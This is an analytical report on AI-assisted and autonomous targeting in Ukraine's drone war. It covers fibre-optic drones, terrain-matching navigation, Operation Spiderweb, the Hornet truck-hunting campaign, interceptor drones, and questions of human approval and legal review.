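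Ukraine took about a year to catch up. Its Unmanned Systems Forces presented a domestically made spool, the Silkworm, in late February 2025. In March Kyrylo Veres, commander of the K-2 drone regiment, estimated that only one in ten Ukrainian drone units was using fibre effectively. Oleksandr's team still flew mostly radio-controlled drones that spring. It was testing products from several manufacturers and had not settled on a way of working. Production rose sharply from the middle of 2025, and the authorities approved more than 80 Ukrainian designs within months.

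The National Guard's 70% may be higher than the share in the rest of the forces, since the Guard includes the Azov Brigade, one of the earliest units to adopt fibre. Even so, the figure is striking because Ukrainian units could buy guidance modules throughout the period in which the share rose. Hezbollah has also adopted fibre, and Sutea mentions reports that Sudanese militias and Mexican cartels have done the same.

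### Finding the way without satellites

A fibre-optic cable of 40 or 50 km is too short for a drone that has to fly 150 km. Such drones normally navigate by satellite signals, which jammers can block or falsify. The alternative is for the drone to navigate by comparing the ground below it with a map.

Before the flight, the crew loads satellite pictures of the area onto the drone's computer. A camera films the ground below, and software searches the stored pictures for matching roads, rivers and contours. The match gives the drone's position, which the autopilot uses to correct the course. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, Ukraine's defence ministry described this method in June 2026 for what it calls "middle strike" drones, which attack supply lines up to 200 km behind the front. The camera, pictures and computer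 are all on board, so the drone needs no outside signal.

Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer supplies Ukraine with such systems, told Euromaidan Press that the matching was one piece among 35 others that have to work together, including the sensors that measure air pressure. Snow can also hide the features the software needs to match.

Navigation software of this kind only calculates the drone's position. If a person chooses a fuel depot as the target before launch, the drone can attack it without recognising anything. The software can also bring a drone to the right stretch of road to attack a truck, but because the truck moves, a pilot or a second piece of software then has to find it.

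Ukraine's ministry describes such a second step. Once the drone reaches its assigned area, software analyses the live video, recognises military equipment, places a tracking marker on it and steers the drone into a dive. The ministry says the software can tell real vehicles from decoys by their shape, surface and heat. It does not mention a person confirming the marked object. Russia's Tyuvik combines map data with a target set by an operator, according to its developers. In May 2025, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare described another Russian drone that navigated by terrain, selected its own targets and needed nobody's permission to strike. The Institute for the Study of War noted that Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day.

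A limit on autonomous navigation would cover a drone aimed at a fuel depot, but it would not address the harder question of whether a person or software chooses a target such as a truck.

### Operation Spiderweb

Mobile phone networks are another way to communicate with a distant drone. In May 2025 dev.ua's *"Shaheeds" are no longer jammed by electronic warfare* reported that Russia's newest long-range attack drones no longer relied on GPS and were using the internet connections of Ukrainian mobile operators. Ukraine used a similar method in Russia on 1 June.

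That day the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, agents had smuggled about 150 drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins, which Russian drivers delivered without knowing what was inside. The drones struck four bases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reported that an attack on a fifth, Ukrainka, failed when munitions exploded on the way.

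The pilots sat in Ukraine and controlled the drones over Russian mobile networks, which carried video and commands with delays that would make an ordinary FPV drone almost impossible to fly. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that hobbyists have used for years, held each drone's height and heading between commands. President Zelensky said that every drone had its own operator.

The SBU wrote in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that some drones lost the signal and continued along a pre-planned route "using AI", and that the warhead went off automatically when the drone made contact with a specific target. Tochnyi's *Delving into “Operation Spider’s Web”*, an analysis by open-source investigators, translates the same passage as the drone "acquiring" the target. Many ordinary warheads detonate on contact, whereas acquiring a target would mean that software found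 the aircraft.

The rest of the evidence suggests, but does not prove, that AI played only a supporting role. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that the AI mainly stabilised the drones and supported the operators, and made no decisions about targets. Tochnyi's analysts saw late corrections and overcorrections in the videos, which are typical of a person steering with a delay. CSIS thinks the SBU probably trained recognition software on old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums to help pilots hit weak points such as fuel tanks, but it found no public confirmation that any drone struck autonomously. Only 41 video clips are public, so it is unknown how the other 76 drones flew.

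Whichever reading is right, people had already chosen the bases, the types of aircraft and the points to hit. Any drone that flew the last stretch alone was heading for an aircraft a planner had picked. Parked bombers are also about as easy to tell from civilian objects as any target in this war. Using the same fallback on a road with both military and civilian traffic would be much harder to defend.

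Russia's aircraft losses are disputed. Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reported an American estimate lower than Ukraine's. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) combined officials' statements with analyses of satellite images. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* and Tochnyi used satellite images and drone footage, and UNITED24 Media's *Is Russia’s strategic air force dying or just playing dead?* cited a count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Russia would repair the damaged aircraft, according to Reuters' *Russia says it will repair bombers damaged by Ukraine’s drones* (2025).

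| Source | Destroyed | Hit, damaged or attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | "Most" of 41 | 41 hit |
| US officials, via Reuters | About 10 | Up to 20 hit, including those destroyed |
| Liang | 12, of which 11 were bombers | No figure |
| Tochnyi | 12 | 3 more heavily damaged, 10 attacked with unclear results |
| The Insider | 15 | Up to 23 affected in all |
| IISS, via UNITED24 Media | No figure | 14 bombers damaged, 7 more possibly affected |
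| Ryabkov, via Reuters | None | Some damaged |

The best-supported estimate is that about a dozen aircraft were destroyed. It could be somewhat low, since satellites do not show every kind of damage. The SBU's figure of 41 equals the number of published clips, and it would be too high if it came from counting them, because the footage shows two drones hitting the same bomber at least once. Some of the aircraft were already out of use before the attack. Tochnyi found moss on several of the bombers, and the A-50 radar plane that was hit had not moved in years. Liang found no evidence that the drones destroyed any Tu-160, a type on the SBU's list. Destroying a dozen aircraft with 117 drones, which CSIS estimates cost $600 to $1,000 each, is still a remarkable result.

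Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that after Spiderweb the Russians had put different coats of paint, and tyres, on their planes so that drones would no longer recognise them from stored images. Spiderweb may have prompted more repainting, but the practice was older. TWZ's *Russia is building huge protective shelters for its strategic bombers* reports that satellite images showed tyres on bombers at the Engels base in August 2023, and says they were there to confuse weapons that match images. In 2024 the EurAsian Times described bombers at a Russian base that seemed to have a darker coat of paint, or were perhaps only silhouettes on the ground.

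Paint is a better-documented defence for trucks. In June 2026 Russian forces were painting zebra-like stripes on vehicles to confuse recognition software. Experts told Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, that no such pattern will work for long, presumably because developers can retrain the software on pictures of striped trucks.

### How far jamming drives autonomy

In mid-2025 Max Makarchuk, the head of AI at Brave1, Ukraine's state accelerator for defence technology, said his team was planning for a front line with no connection between pilot and drone. A year later most of the National Guard's drones were connected to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. Jamming is not the only reason for autonomy, but the cable seems to have removed much of the demand for autonomy in attacks within its range. The pilot still picks the target with the cable, as with terminal guidance.

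Beyond the cable's range, jamming is a much stronger reason to use autonomous targeting. Ukraine's ministry says the AI in its middle-strike drones is meant to overcome jamming and get past air defences. Shipovich considers AI targeting most effective at 40 to 120 km, against fixed objects such as radars and jamming stations, where the risk of hitting one's own troops is lower. If commanders want to hit moving trucks at that distance, the trucks have to be found first, and the lack of a dependable link is a direct reason to use software that selects targets. Much of the fibre comes from China, and a shortage could create the same pressure closer to the front.

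The need to save manpower also favours autonomy at every distance, and a fibre-optic cable does not reduce that need, because each drone still occupies a pilot from launch to impact. Spiderweb used one operator per drone, so it needed 117 pilots for one morning's attack. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a front line that machines increasingly hold, and Thomas reported that Fedorov called in September for an "Army of Robots". Euromaidan Press puts the limit for a human pilot at about five drones at once and suggests that software might control hundreds. Software that steers only the last 500 metres saves little labour, because a pilot has already spent the flight looking for a target. The large savings come only when the software also searches for and selects targets.

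This makes the shortage of soldiers a more lasting cause of autonomous target selection than jamming, though the evidence is mostly the hopes of officials and developers. By mid-2025 Ukrainian forces had flown more than a hundred missions with Swarmer software that lets a group of drones decide which one strikes first. That is progress, but on a small scale compared with millions of FPV flights. Safety is another reason for autonomy, because Russia's Rubicon units hunt Ukrainian drone pilots, who could work from further back if their drones needed less attention.

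The Institute for the Study of War lists faster decisions among the benefits that both armies seek, but speed matters less in attacks on ground targets than in intercepting drones. A pilot's extra second rarely saves a parked truck, but at high closing speeds even a small delay can spoil an interception.

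## Swift Beat's Bumblebee and Hornet drones

Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat makes two of the best-known AI drones in the war, the short-range Bumblebee and the Hornet, which is used against trucks far behind the front. Schmidt previously ran Google and chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He told Nathan Gardels in *AI & Drones*, a *Noema* interview, that his many trips to Ukraine over four years had changed his mind about almost everything he thought he knew about war. The company now trades as Perennial Autonomy, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

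### Drones at cost price

On 3 July 2025, Schmidt and Ukraine's then defence minister, Rustem Umerov, signed a memorandum in Denmark. Swift Beat would give Ukraine priority and sell it the drones at cost, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). The plan was for hundreds of thousands of drones that year and more in 2026, including interceptors, reconnaissance drones and medium-range strike drones.

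The only public delivery figure is much smaller. In April 2026, a source close to the company confirmed that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces had received tens of thousands of Bumblebees, without saying over what period (Rozouvan (2026), *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, Janes). That count leaves out the company's other models and any drones that went to the National Guard, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing, but it would take a lot of those other drones to account for the difference.

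In return for selling at cost, Swift Beat gets to test its drones in a war. The presidential announcement says the company tests them on Ukrainian territory. Russian industry sources quoted in *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) regard the Hornet as a flying test bed whose makers keep changing the design in response to combat experience. The US Army has been training with Hornets in Germany, and in January 2026 an American military task force awarded the company an agreement for a newer Bumblebee. Combat experience presumably helped Swift Beat win these customers.

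A reporter just back from the front ran into Schmidt in an expensive bar in Kyiv. In The New Republic's *The Horrifying, AI-Enhanced Future of War Is Here*, the reporter called it a mystery what Schmidt was doing in a war zone.

### The Bumblebee

The Bumblebee is a small four-rotor FPV drone. Its software recognises possible targets in the camera picture, and the operator chooses from them, according to the source who spoke to Janes. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) summarises a March 2026 account by soldiers of the Khartia brigade, a National Guard unit that flies the drone. They said the software then picks out a particular target from the whole set it knows, locks on and guides the drone to the hit, with or without a pilot, including under jamming.

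With The Fourth Law's TFL-1, the pilot has to find a target and the software only follows it. The Bumblebee's software also does part of the searching. The operator can still refuse every target on the screen, but the software directs the operator's attention to some objects and away from others. A tired soldier looking at a poor picture may accept the first suggestion.

The drone was at the front before the July memorandum. C. J. Chivers reported in the New York Times in December 2025 that, according to its maker, it had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. That is enough to find out whether a drone works, but it was a tiny share of the war's drone flights. The figure also doesn't show how many of those flights hit anything.

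If the Bumblebee loses contact after the operator has chosen a target, it finishes the attack on its own, like other drones with terminal guidance. It is less clear what happens if the link fails before the operator chooses. Janes' source said the company built the drone "to not be fully autonomous" and does not support autonomous selection or engagement of targets, which implies that the drone should not attack. Khartia's phrase "without a pilot" probably refers to the last stretch after lock-on, which would fit the company's position, but it could also mean that the drone picks a target from its set unaided. Neither Janes' source nor Khartia specifies whether a Bumblebee that loses contact early hovers, turns back or falls.

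### From the front line to the supply roads

The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone that crews launch from a catapult. Estimates of its price range from just under €5,000 to $6,000, roughly ten times the price of an ordinary FPV drone. Shumlianskyi reports that Ukrainian units have had it since spring 2025 and at first used it near the front.

Azov, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard, initiated the move to attacking supply roads. One of its drone officers explained the reasoning to Altman (2026) in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Russian supplies travel by train and long-haul lorry far from the front, then by truck, and finally by car or on a soldier's back. The officer said a car brings up perhaps 40 litres of fuel, whereas a tanker carries several tonnes. A tanker with five tonnes of diesel would carry about as much fuel as 150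 such cars. Russia also has to spread its defences more thinly the deeper the drones can go.

The officer said the standard Hornet has a range of about 50 km. Azov changed its propulsion and added terminals for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, and the officer said the modified drones can reach up to 250 km. The first tests took place in early winter, and Azov began using the drones in combat about a month later, in January or February 2026. In the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (2026), Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said the idea was the unit's own and the manufacturer was happy to see it.

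Azov began publishing videos of strikes on trucks in April. By the end of May, other units had joined in with other drones, and the defence ministry had put 5 billion hryvnias (about $113 million) into a programme called "Logistical Lockdown". Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale AI guidance on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on these longer-range drones to spring 2026, about a year later. Part of that step, adapting an existing short-range drone to attack road convoys, took a front-line unit a few weeks.

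### What the strikes did to Russian supply

Several groups have counted the strikes from published videos. The figures below come from the Kyiv Independent, except the last, which is from BBC News' *Ukraine using AI drones to strike vital convoys supplying Russian troops* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Tochnyi | April 2026 | 55 strikes on supply vehicles, each with a confirmed location |
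| Tochnyi | May 2026 | 130 strikes, counted the same way |
| Kyiv Independent | Spring 2026 | More than 50 strikes, from Azov's footage alone |
| Ukrainian Security and Cooperation Center, citing military intelligence | Not given | 125 trucks hit, over 80 of them destroyed or burnt |
| BBC Verify | One week in late May 2026 | At least 14 attacks on supply vehicles |

Tochnyi's May figure averages about 29 strikes a week, twice what the BBC confirmed. All of these counts are probably too low, because many strikes never appear online or can't be matched to a place. They are also a poor measure of Hornet strikes in particular, because Azov flies Ukrainian Darts drones on the same roads, the Nemesis brigade used a model it has kept secret, and military intelligence has its own.

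Published videos can't give a hit rate either, because units rarely post their misses. The only figure in circulation, a success rate above 80% for the Hornet, comes from a Russian Telegram channel that studies Ukrainian drones. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 investigation, repeats the figure. A Russian source has little reason to exaggerate the drone's success, although a specialist who wants commanders to take it seriously might. Shumlianskyi reports misses in which the automatic lock-on failed to account for small obstacles in the way.

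The effects on the ground are easier to see. On 21 May the Russian-appointed governor of occupied Kherson region restricted non-essential traffic on the R-280, the main road from Rostov to Crimea. Filling stations in Sevastopol ran out of petrol, and drivers queued for fuel in Melitopol and Mariupol. Russian military bloggers, who usually play down Ukrainian successes, wrote that Russia had no answer. One wrote that soldiers who had recently patrolled at ease 50 km behind the front were now under attack there.

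How much this weakened the Russian army is less certain. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, saw a noticeable effect on the front line in July, but it relied on the same figure of 130 strikes in May. The BBC noted that Ukraine was starting to regain more ground than it lost for the first time since 2023. Axe thinks the drones may prove decisive. Lee told the Kyiv Independent that they would clearly have some effect on Russian offensives but that its overall size was still unclear. Ukraine was also striking refineries, depots and air defences, which would also cause queues at filling stations. The attacks on trucks probably contributed to the queues, and the best evidence is the traffic restrictions, which the governor attributed to the drones.

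According to the Azov officer, Russia responded with nets, interceptors and men with shotguns posted every 50 metres along critical roads. Russia also captured a Hornet and took it apart, but did not get the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*.

### Who picks the truck

Azov's crews divide the roads into sections and send drones along them in what the officer called "hunting mode". Intelligence officers set the target priorities beforehand, such as a type of vehicle carrying a type of cargo. The drone flies along its section until a suitable target appears.

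Khomenko's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO–Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* reports, citing the German newspaper Bild, that the software highlights and ranks possible targets and an operator approves one before the strike. Shumlianskyi gives a similar account, in which on-screen prompts name the type of each object and the operator decides. Lock-on usually happens at 300 to 500 metres. At the Hornet's diving speed of about 200 km/h, that leaves five to nine seconds between the decision and the impact, less than with the TFL-1.

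Other accounts describe a larger role for the software. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the Hornet could select its target independently and recognise a Russian truck even without a connection to its pilot. He added that the precise role of AI remained unclear. Viktor Taran, who heads a Ukrainian training centre for drone operators, describes a drone that can still identify and hit its target if the link fails in the final stage of flight. Trench Art's *Ukraine Has A Truck-Hunting A.I. Drone* (2026) says in its headline that the Hornet needs very little help from its operators. When France 24 asked for clarification, Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on how operators pilot the drone, and the Ukrainian army did not reply.

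The Azov officer told Altman that the software could recognise and engage a target without the operator, but that Azov does not use it that way. Its policy is that only the operator decides to strike, because the unit does not want to rely too much on AI. This agrees with Ukraine's official policy of human approval. It also explains most of the disagreement between the accounts. Those describing a human choosing from a list and those describing a drone that can choose for itself may all be right, because the first describe how the drone is used and the second describe what it can do.

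That is hard to reconcile with the company's position that it does not support autonomous target selection. Altman had asked about Hornets and Darts together, so the officer may have been referring to the Dart, which is Ukrainian. Units also rebuild the Hornets they receive, and may have changed more than the engine and the antennas. Or Janes' source, who was talking about the Bumblebee, may have described the company's policy rather than everything its software can do.

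If a Hornet loses contact before anyone has chosen a target, its behavior therefore seems to depend on how the crew set it up. Under Azov's policy, it should not attack. Crews can program the drone to self-destruct, which is one obvious way to handle this case, although Shumlianskyi does not link the two. A less scrupulous or more desperate unit could presumably let the drone find and attack a target on its own. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a person or the drone had chosen the target, because the published videos show a red square appearing around a truck and the drone diving, and the square would probably look the same either way.

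Because Azov uses Starlink, an operator can still call off a strike by a drone 160 km behind the front, just as an operator near the front can with a drone on a fibre-optic cable. This weakens the argument that drones must select their own targets at long range, at least while SpaceX, an American company, keeps the service running. When Altman asked whether Azov had needed SpaceX's permission, the officer said that Starlink was only one of several systems in use and referred the question to the government.

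The officer also played down jamming, which he estimated made up only about 10% of Russia's efforts against drones. He said one of the main benefits of AI was that crews could launch several drones at once. A satellite link does not save manpower in this way. An operator who approves strikes for five drones has less time to look at each target.

Schmidt expects the operator's role to shrink, and told Gardels that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". He also expects any capable army to let a drone complete its attack alone once jamming has cut the link, because the drone would otherwise be wasted. He warned of an "asymmetry of restraint", in which an army that requires human permission for drone strikes risks losing to one that does not. He compared this to poison gas in the First World War, which each side felt forced to use once the other had.

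Schmidt has a financial interest in this forecast, though he offered it as a warning. As for gas, states banned its use in war in 1925, and European armies largely kept it off the battlefield in the Second World War even though they had stocks. Part of the reason was that gas was not very useful against prepared troops, whereas a $5,000 drone that can destroy a fuel tanker is clearly useful.

### Trucks, vans and buses

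A road 100 km behind the front carries civilian traffic, so the campaign depends on distinguishing military vehicles from civilian ones. Russian officials claim that the Hornet can't do this. Popov's *Мирошник раскрыл имя владельца выпускающей БПЛА Hornet компании*, on the Russian state broadcaster's website, reports that the Foreign Ministry envoy Rodion Miroshnik accused Ukraine in June 2026 of using the drone against civilian sites. In October, a Russian specialist claimed in Sputnik Brasil's *Confunde caminhões com ônibus* (2026) that the Hornet has no advanced AI and confuses trucks with buses.

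Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the claim serves Moscow by belittling the drone and presenting its strikes as attacks on civilians. The error is still plausible, because a bus and a covered truck have similar shapes and cheap cameras make them look more alike. An operator who approves each strike can catch the mistake if the picture is good enough and there is time to look. Without that approval, the drone could target a passenger bus because of its shape.

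Even perfect recognition of trucks would not settle whether a strike was lawful. Tankers supply civilian filling stations as well as tanks, and the BBC lists food among the cargoes on these roads. Published images also show Hornets about to hit vans, including a "buhanka", a boxy Soviet-designed van that both soldiers and civilians drive. The van in the image may well have been military, but software can't determine that from its shape. An operator might be able to, from markings, soldiers riding in it or an intelligence report about a particular convoy. The duty to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt applies to the driver, and there is more doubt about a driver that far from the front than about someone in a trench.

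Shumlianskyi mentions another pattern, in which a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry. He suggests that the anti-drone teams along the roads may be on its priority list. Alternatively, an operator may have redirected the drone by hand. If the software made the switch, it moved from a vehicle to people, who are harder to classify and may be trying to surrender.

Schmidt defends the accuracy of FPV drones by saying that they have caused minimal collateral damage in the engagements he has seen, far less than artillery that flattens a city block. But he was speaking of drones flown by trained operators, whose judgement helped make the strikes accurate, so the same accuracy should not be assumed for drones that choose their own targets.

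### Testing and legal review

Most of the testing on record concerns whether the drones work. Azov tested its modified Hornets for about a month before using them in combat. Swift Beat tests in Ukraine, and the US Army has been assessing the Bumblebee for reconnaissance and for use against other drones. Lawyers would most want to know how often the software marks a bus or an ambulance as a truck, and how that changes at dusk, in snow or at the edge of the camera's range, but none of the three has published this.

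No legal review of either drone is public. Ukraine may still have conducted one, since Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews. Article 36 covers new methods of warfare as well as new weapons, so a new use of an existing drone may also need review. If Ukraine reviewed the Hornet when it arrived in spring 2025, it reviewed a drone meant for the last 50 km before the front, where almost everything that moves belongs to an army. Azov then gave the Hornet several times the range and sent it to look for targets on public highways. Even if the recognition software stayed the same, a truck it detected there was more likely to be civilian.

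The Azov officer would like units to do more of this, and he advised the US Army to give every unit its own drone laboratory because equipment becomes obsolete within about three months. A legal review that took longer than that would finish after the drone was already obsolete. The unit itself could do a quicker check, which might need to cover only changes that affect where the drone searches for targets, what its software is set to detect, or what it does when the link fails.

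## Interceptor drones and gun turrets against Russian drones

Perennial Autonomy, the company behind the Bumblebee and the Hornet, also makes Merops, a system that hunts other drones. Such weapons meet fewer objections than others that use machine targeting, because their targets have nobody on board. The main target is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran and sends against Ukrainian cities and power stations. Russia launched 6,473 of them in October 2026, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026).

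### Why interception favours automation

Older Shaheds have propeller engines and fly at less than 200 km/h. Russia's newer jet-powered models reach about 400 km/h according to *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), or up to 600 km/h according to *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds* (Culverwell, 2026). Ukraine's mobile machine-gun crews used to have about a minute to react. They may have only six seconds against the faster drones, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026).

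Video delay handicaps interceptor pilots even more than pilots attacking vehicles, because a Shahed crossing in front of an interceptor at 180 km/h moves five metres, about twice its wingspan, in a tenth of a second. Russia has also fitted Shaheds with systems that make them dodge. The Kyiv Independent quotes an argument that software on the interceptor can respond to the dodging better than an operator, who has to cope with the delay and can't feel gusts of wind.

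Some Shaheds now carry jammers to defeat cheap interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The interceptor's link is then worst at the end of the chase, as it is when FPV drones attack jammer-protected vehicles. Russia has also gone back to flying its drones low. This makes interception harder, according to RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*, because the target blends into the ground behind it and the supporting radars have connection problems.

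Ukraine also has too few crews for its size. In February 2026 Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands its unmanned air defence, said that interceptor production was not a problem and staffing was the biggest challenge. He appealed for gamers and IT specialists to join (Romanenko 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Production figures support his claim. Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day by early 2026, according to Just Security, but the army flew only about 6,300 interceptor missions in February, or 225 a day.

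Since April, crews have been able to control some interceptors from thousands of kilometres away, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month* (2026). This lets one crew cover several regions without travelling. The distance probably adds delay, which is another reason to automate the last part of the chase.

### One engagement with a LITAVR

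The LITAVR is an interceptor drone from the Ukrainian company F-Drones. The pilot uses radar data to fly towards the Shahed, then looks for it through a daylight or thermal camera. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* reports that the terminal guidance system highlights the target from up to 2 km away, depending on the weather. The operator confirms by eye that it is the right target and presses an "Intercept" button. The interceptor then pursues the target by itself, but the pilot can still control the thrust and detonate the drone remotely.

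In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h*, the pilot does slightly less, controlling only speed in this last phase. The software steers in both accounts. If the pilot finds no target, they switch the detonator to a safe mode and fly the LITAVR back to base.

The LITAVR's top speed is 300 km/h according to Censor.NET and 350 km/h according to the ministry. At 300 km/h, it would close a 2 km gap with a propeller-driven Shahed in about 15 seconds head-on or about a minute from behind, but it could not catch a jet-powered Shahed from behind.

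Losing the link after the operator presses the button is usually less serious against a Shahed than in an attack on a road, because a Shahed has no crew who might surrender and will not stop next to a civilian vehicle.

F-Drones began developing the LITAVR in autumn 2024 and started deliveries a year later. Terminal guidance has been standard since March 2026, and the company kept the price at 83,000 hryvnias (about $1,900) by accepting a lower profit. Censor.NET says the guidance works essentially as it does on ordinary FPV drones, so F-Drones could borrow an approach that others had already tried against trucks and tanks.

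Another Ukrainian interceptor moves the human decision earlier. In June 2026 the government announced that this interceptor had shot down a Shahed in the Kharkiv region with 95% of the process automated, from launch to destruction. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors*, the operator follows targets in real time, selects one and orders the attack, and the system then flies there and identifies the enemy drone by itself. The operator is presumably choosing from radar tracks, so a person approves the target before any camera on the interceptor has seen it, whereas a LITAVR pilot looks at the object first.

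### Merops and Sky Sentinel

Merops consists of a ground control station, a launcher and an interceptor called the Surveyor, according to Janes. A Surveyor costs about $15,000, roughly eight times as much as a LITAVR. Charter 97 (2025), summarising Business Insider, reports that an operator can fly the Surveyor by hand, or it can home in on its target using thermal, radio-frequency or radar sensors. US forces have also used Merops to protect their troops from Iranian Shaheds, according to The War Zone's *Cheap interceptor drones proven in Ukraine protected U.S. troops against Iranian Shaheds* (2026).

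American officers' praise for Merops is hard to reconcile with other figures. A US general told reporters in November 2025 that it accounted for up to 40% of the Shaheds shot down. Three months later, Cherevashenko put the share for all interceptor drones at 30%, so the general's figure can only have applied to some areas or periods. A US Army major told Janes that Merops had destroyed about $200 million worth of Shaheds with $15 million worth of interceptors. At $15,000 each, $15 million would buy 1,000 interceptors. Even if every one hit, each Shahed would have to be worth $200,000, and most estimates are between $35,000 and $100,000.

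Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian turret that carries a heavy machine gun. Kabachynskyi's *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones*, published by a government-backed outlet, says that once crews set the turret up and connect it to radar data, it detects, tracks and fires at drones "all on its own". ITC.ua's *Hunter of Shahed* says that a person must authorise the turret to fire, to reduce the risk of error. Both may be right if the turret has two modes, as many air defence guns do. The crew would then choose whether it works under human approval or human supervision.

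| | LITAVR | Merops | Sky Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Interceptor drone | Interceptor drone | Machine-gun turret |
| Price | About $1,900 per drone | About $15,000 per drone | About $150,000 per reusable turret |
| Human decision | Confirms the target by eye and presses a button | Flies the drone or lets it home in by itself | Authorises fire, or only switches the turret on, depending on the account |
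| In use | Deliveries since autumn 2025 | Combat tests since mid-2024 | More than 12 around Kyiv and 5 in the Sumy region in 2026 |

The turret numbers come from UNITED24 (2026), the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform. It raised 15 million hryvnias for the five turrets in the Sumy region, or about $68,000 each. Either the price has fallen by more than half or another source covered part of the cost.

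### Interception rates and costs

Ukraine's interceptor drones destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones in February 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*, and more than 3,500 in May, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's small air defense network downs 3,500 drones in May* (2026). Both figures come from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi. The 70% in Ukrinform's headline is interceptors' share of the Shaheds shot down around Kyiv, not their success rate.

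President Zelensky has put the average success rate of interceptor drones at 68%, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills*. But Syrskyi's February figures work out to one kill for every four flights. Zelensky may have counted only interceptors that reached a target, while Syrskyi's total also includes flights that found nothing.

Interceptors look cheap at either success rate. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) gives a price of $3,000 to $5,000 per interceptor. At Zelensky's rate, a kill would cost about $4,400 to $7,400. At the February rate, it would cost $12,600 to $21,000 if no interceptors came back, and less in practice because some do. A Shahed costs Russia at least $35,000, and a Patriot missile costs over $3 million.

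Kabachynskyi claims that the 10 to 30 Sky Sentinels needed to protect a city cost less than one interceptor missile from many traditional systems. Ten turrets do cost less than a Patriot missile, but thirty would cost $4.5 million, more than the missile. Turrets can be reused, so their cost per kill falls the longer they survive. *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv* (Vivdych, 2026) reports the defence ministry's count for one month. The ministry also credited turrets in a private air defence project with more than 60 targets, but that figure is doubtful because the ministry had given the same number two weeks earlier for all private teams.

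Jet-powered drones have made interception harder. In October Ukraine's defences as a whole destroyed 89% of conventional Shaheds but only 66% of jet-powered ones, according to the Armed Forces. The totals imply that about 4,000 of the month's Shaheds had jet engines, and that these made up more than 80% of those Ukraine failed to destroy. The rate for jets rose to 77% in the last week of November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). That is only one week, but faster interceptors had started to arrive by then. Katola reported in September that one of them had destroyed its first jet-powered drones and was moving towards mass production.

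### The precedent of automatic missile defence

Navies have let machines make this kind of decision for decades. The US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, in 1980. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, Phalanx detects incoming missiles, tracks them and opens fire without further orders, though the crew can stop it at any time. A land version has protected bases from rockets and mortar shells since the Iraq war.

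Speed is the most obvious reason states accept these weapons. A missile flying at just under the speed of sound covers its last two kilometres in about seven seconds. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark*, whose crew had left its Phalanx gun in standby mode, and killed 37 sailors.

The type of target matters at least as much. The strongest moral objection to autonomous weapons, that a machine should not decide to kill a person, does not apply to shooting down a missile. The hardest legal judgements do not arise either, because a missile cannot be a civilian or a wounded soldier. It makes sense to set the software to fire when in doubt, because firing at a decoy wastes ammunition, while ignoring a real missile may kill people. That setting would be indefensible for a drone that attacks trucks on a public road.

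These guns also stay in one place, beside a crew that knows what else is flying nearby. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons reflects all of these reasons. It exempts weapons from special senior review if they defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, an operator supervises them, and they select objects rather than people as targets.

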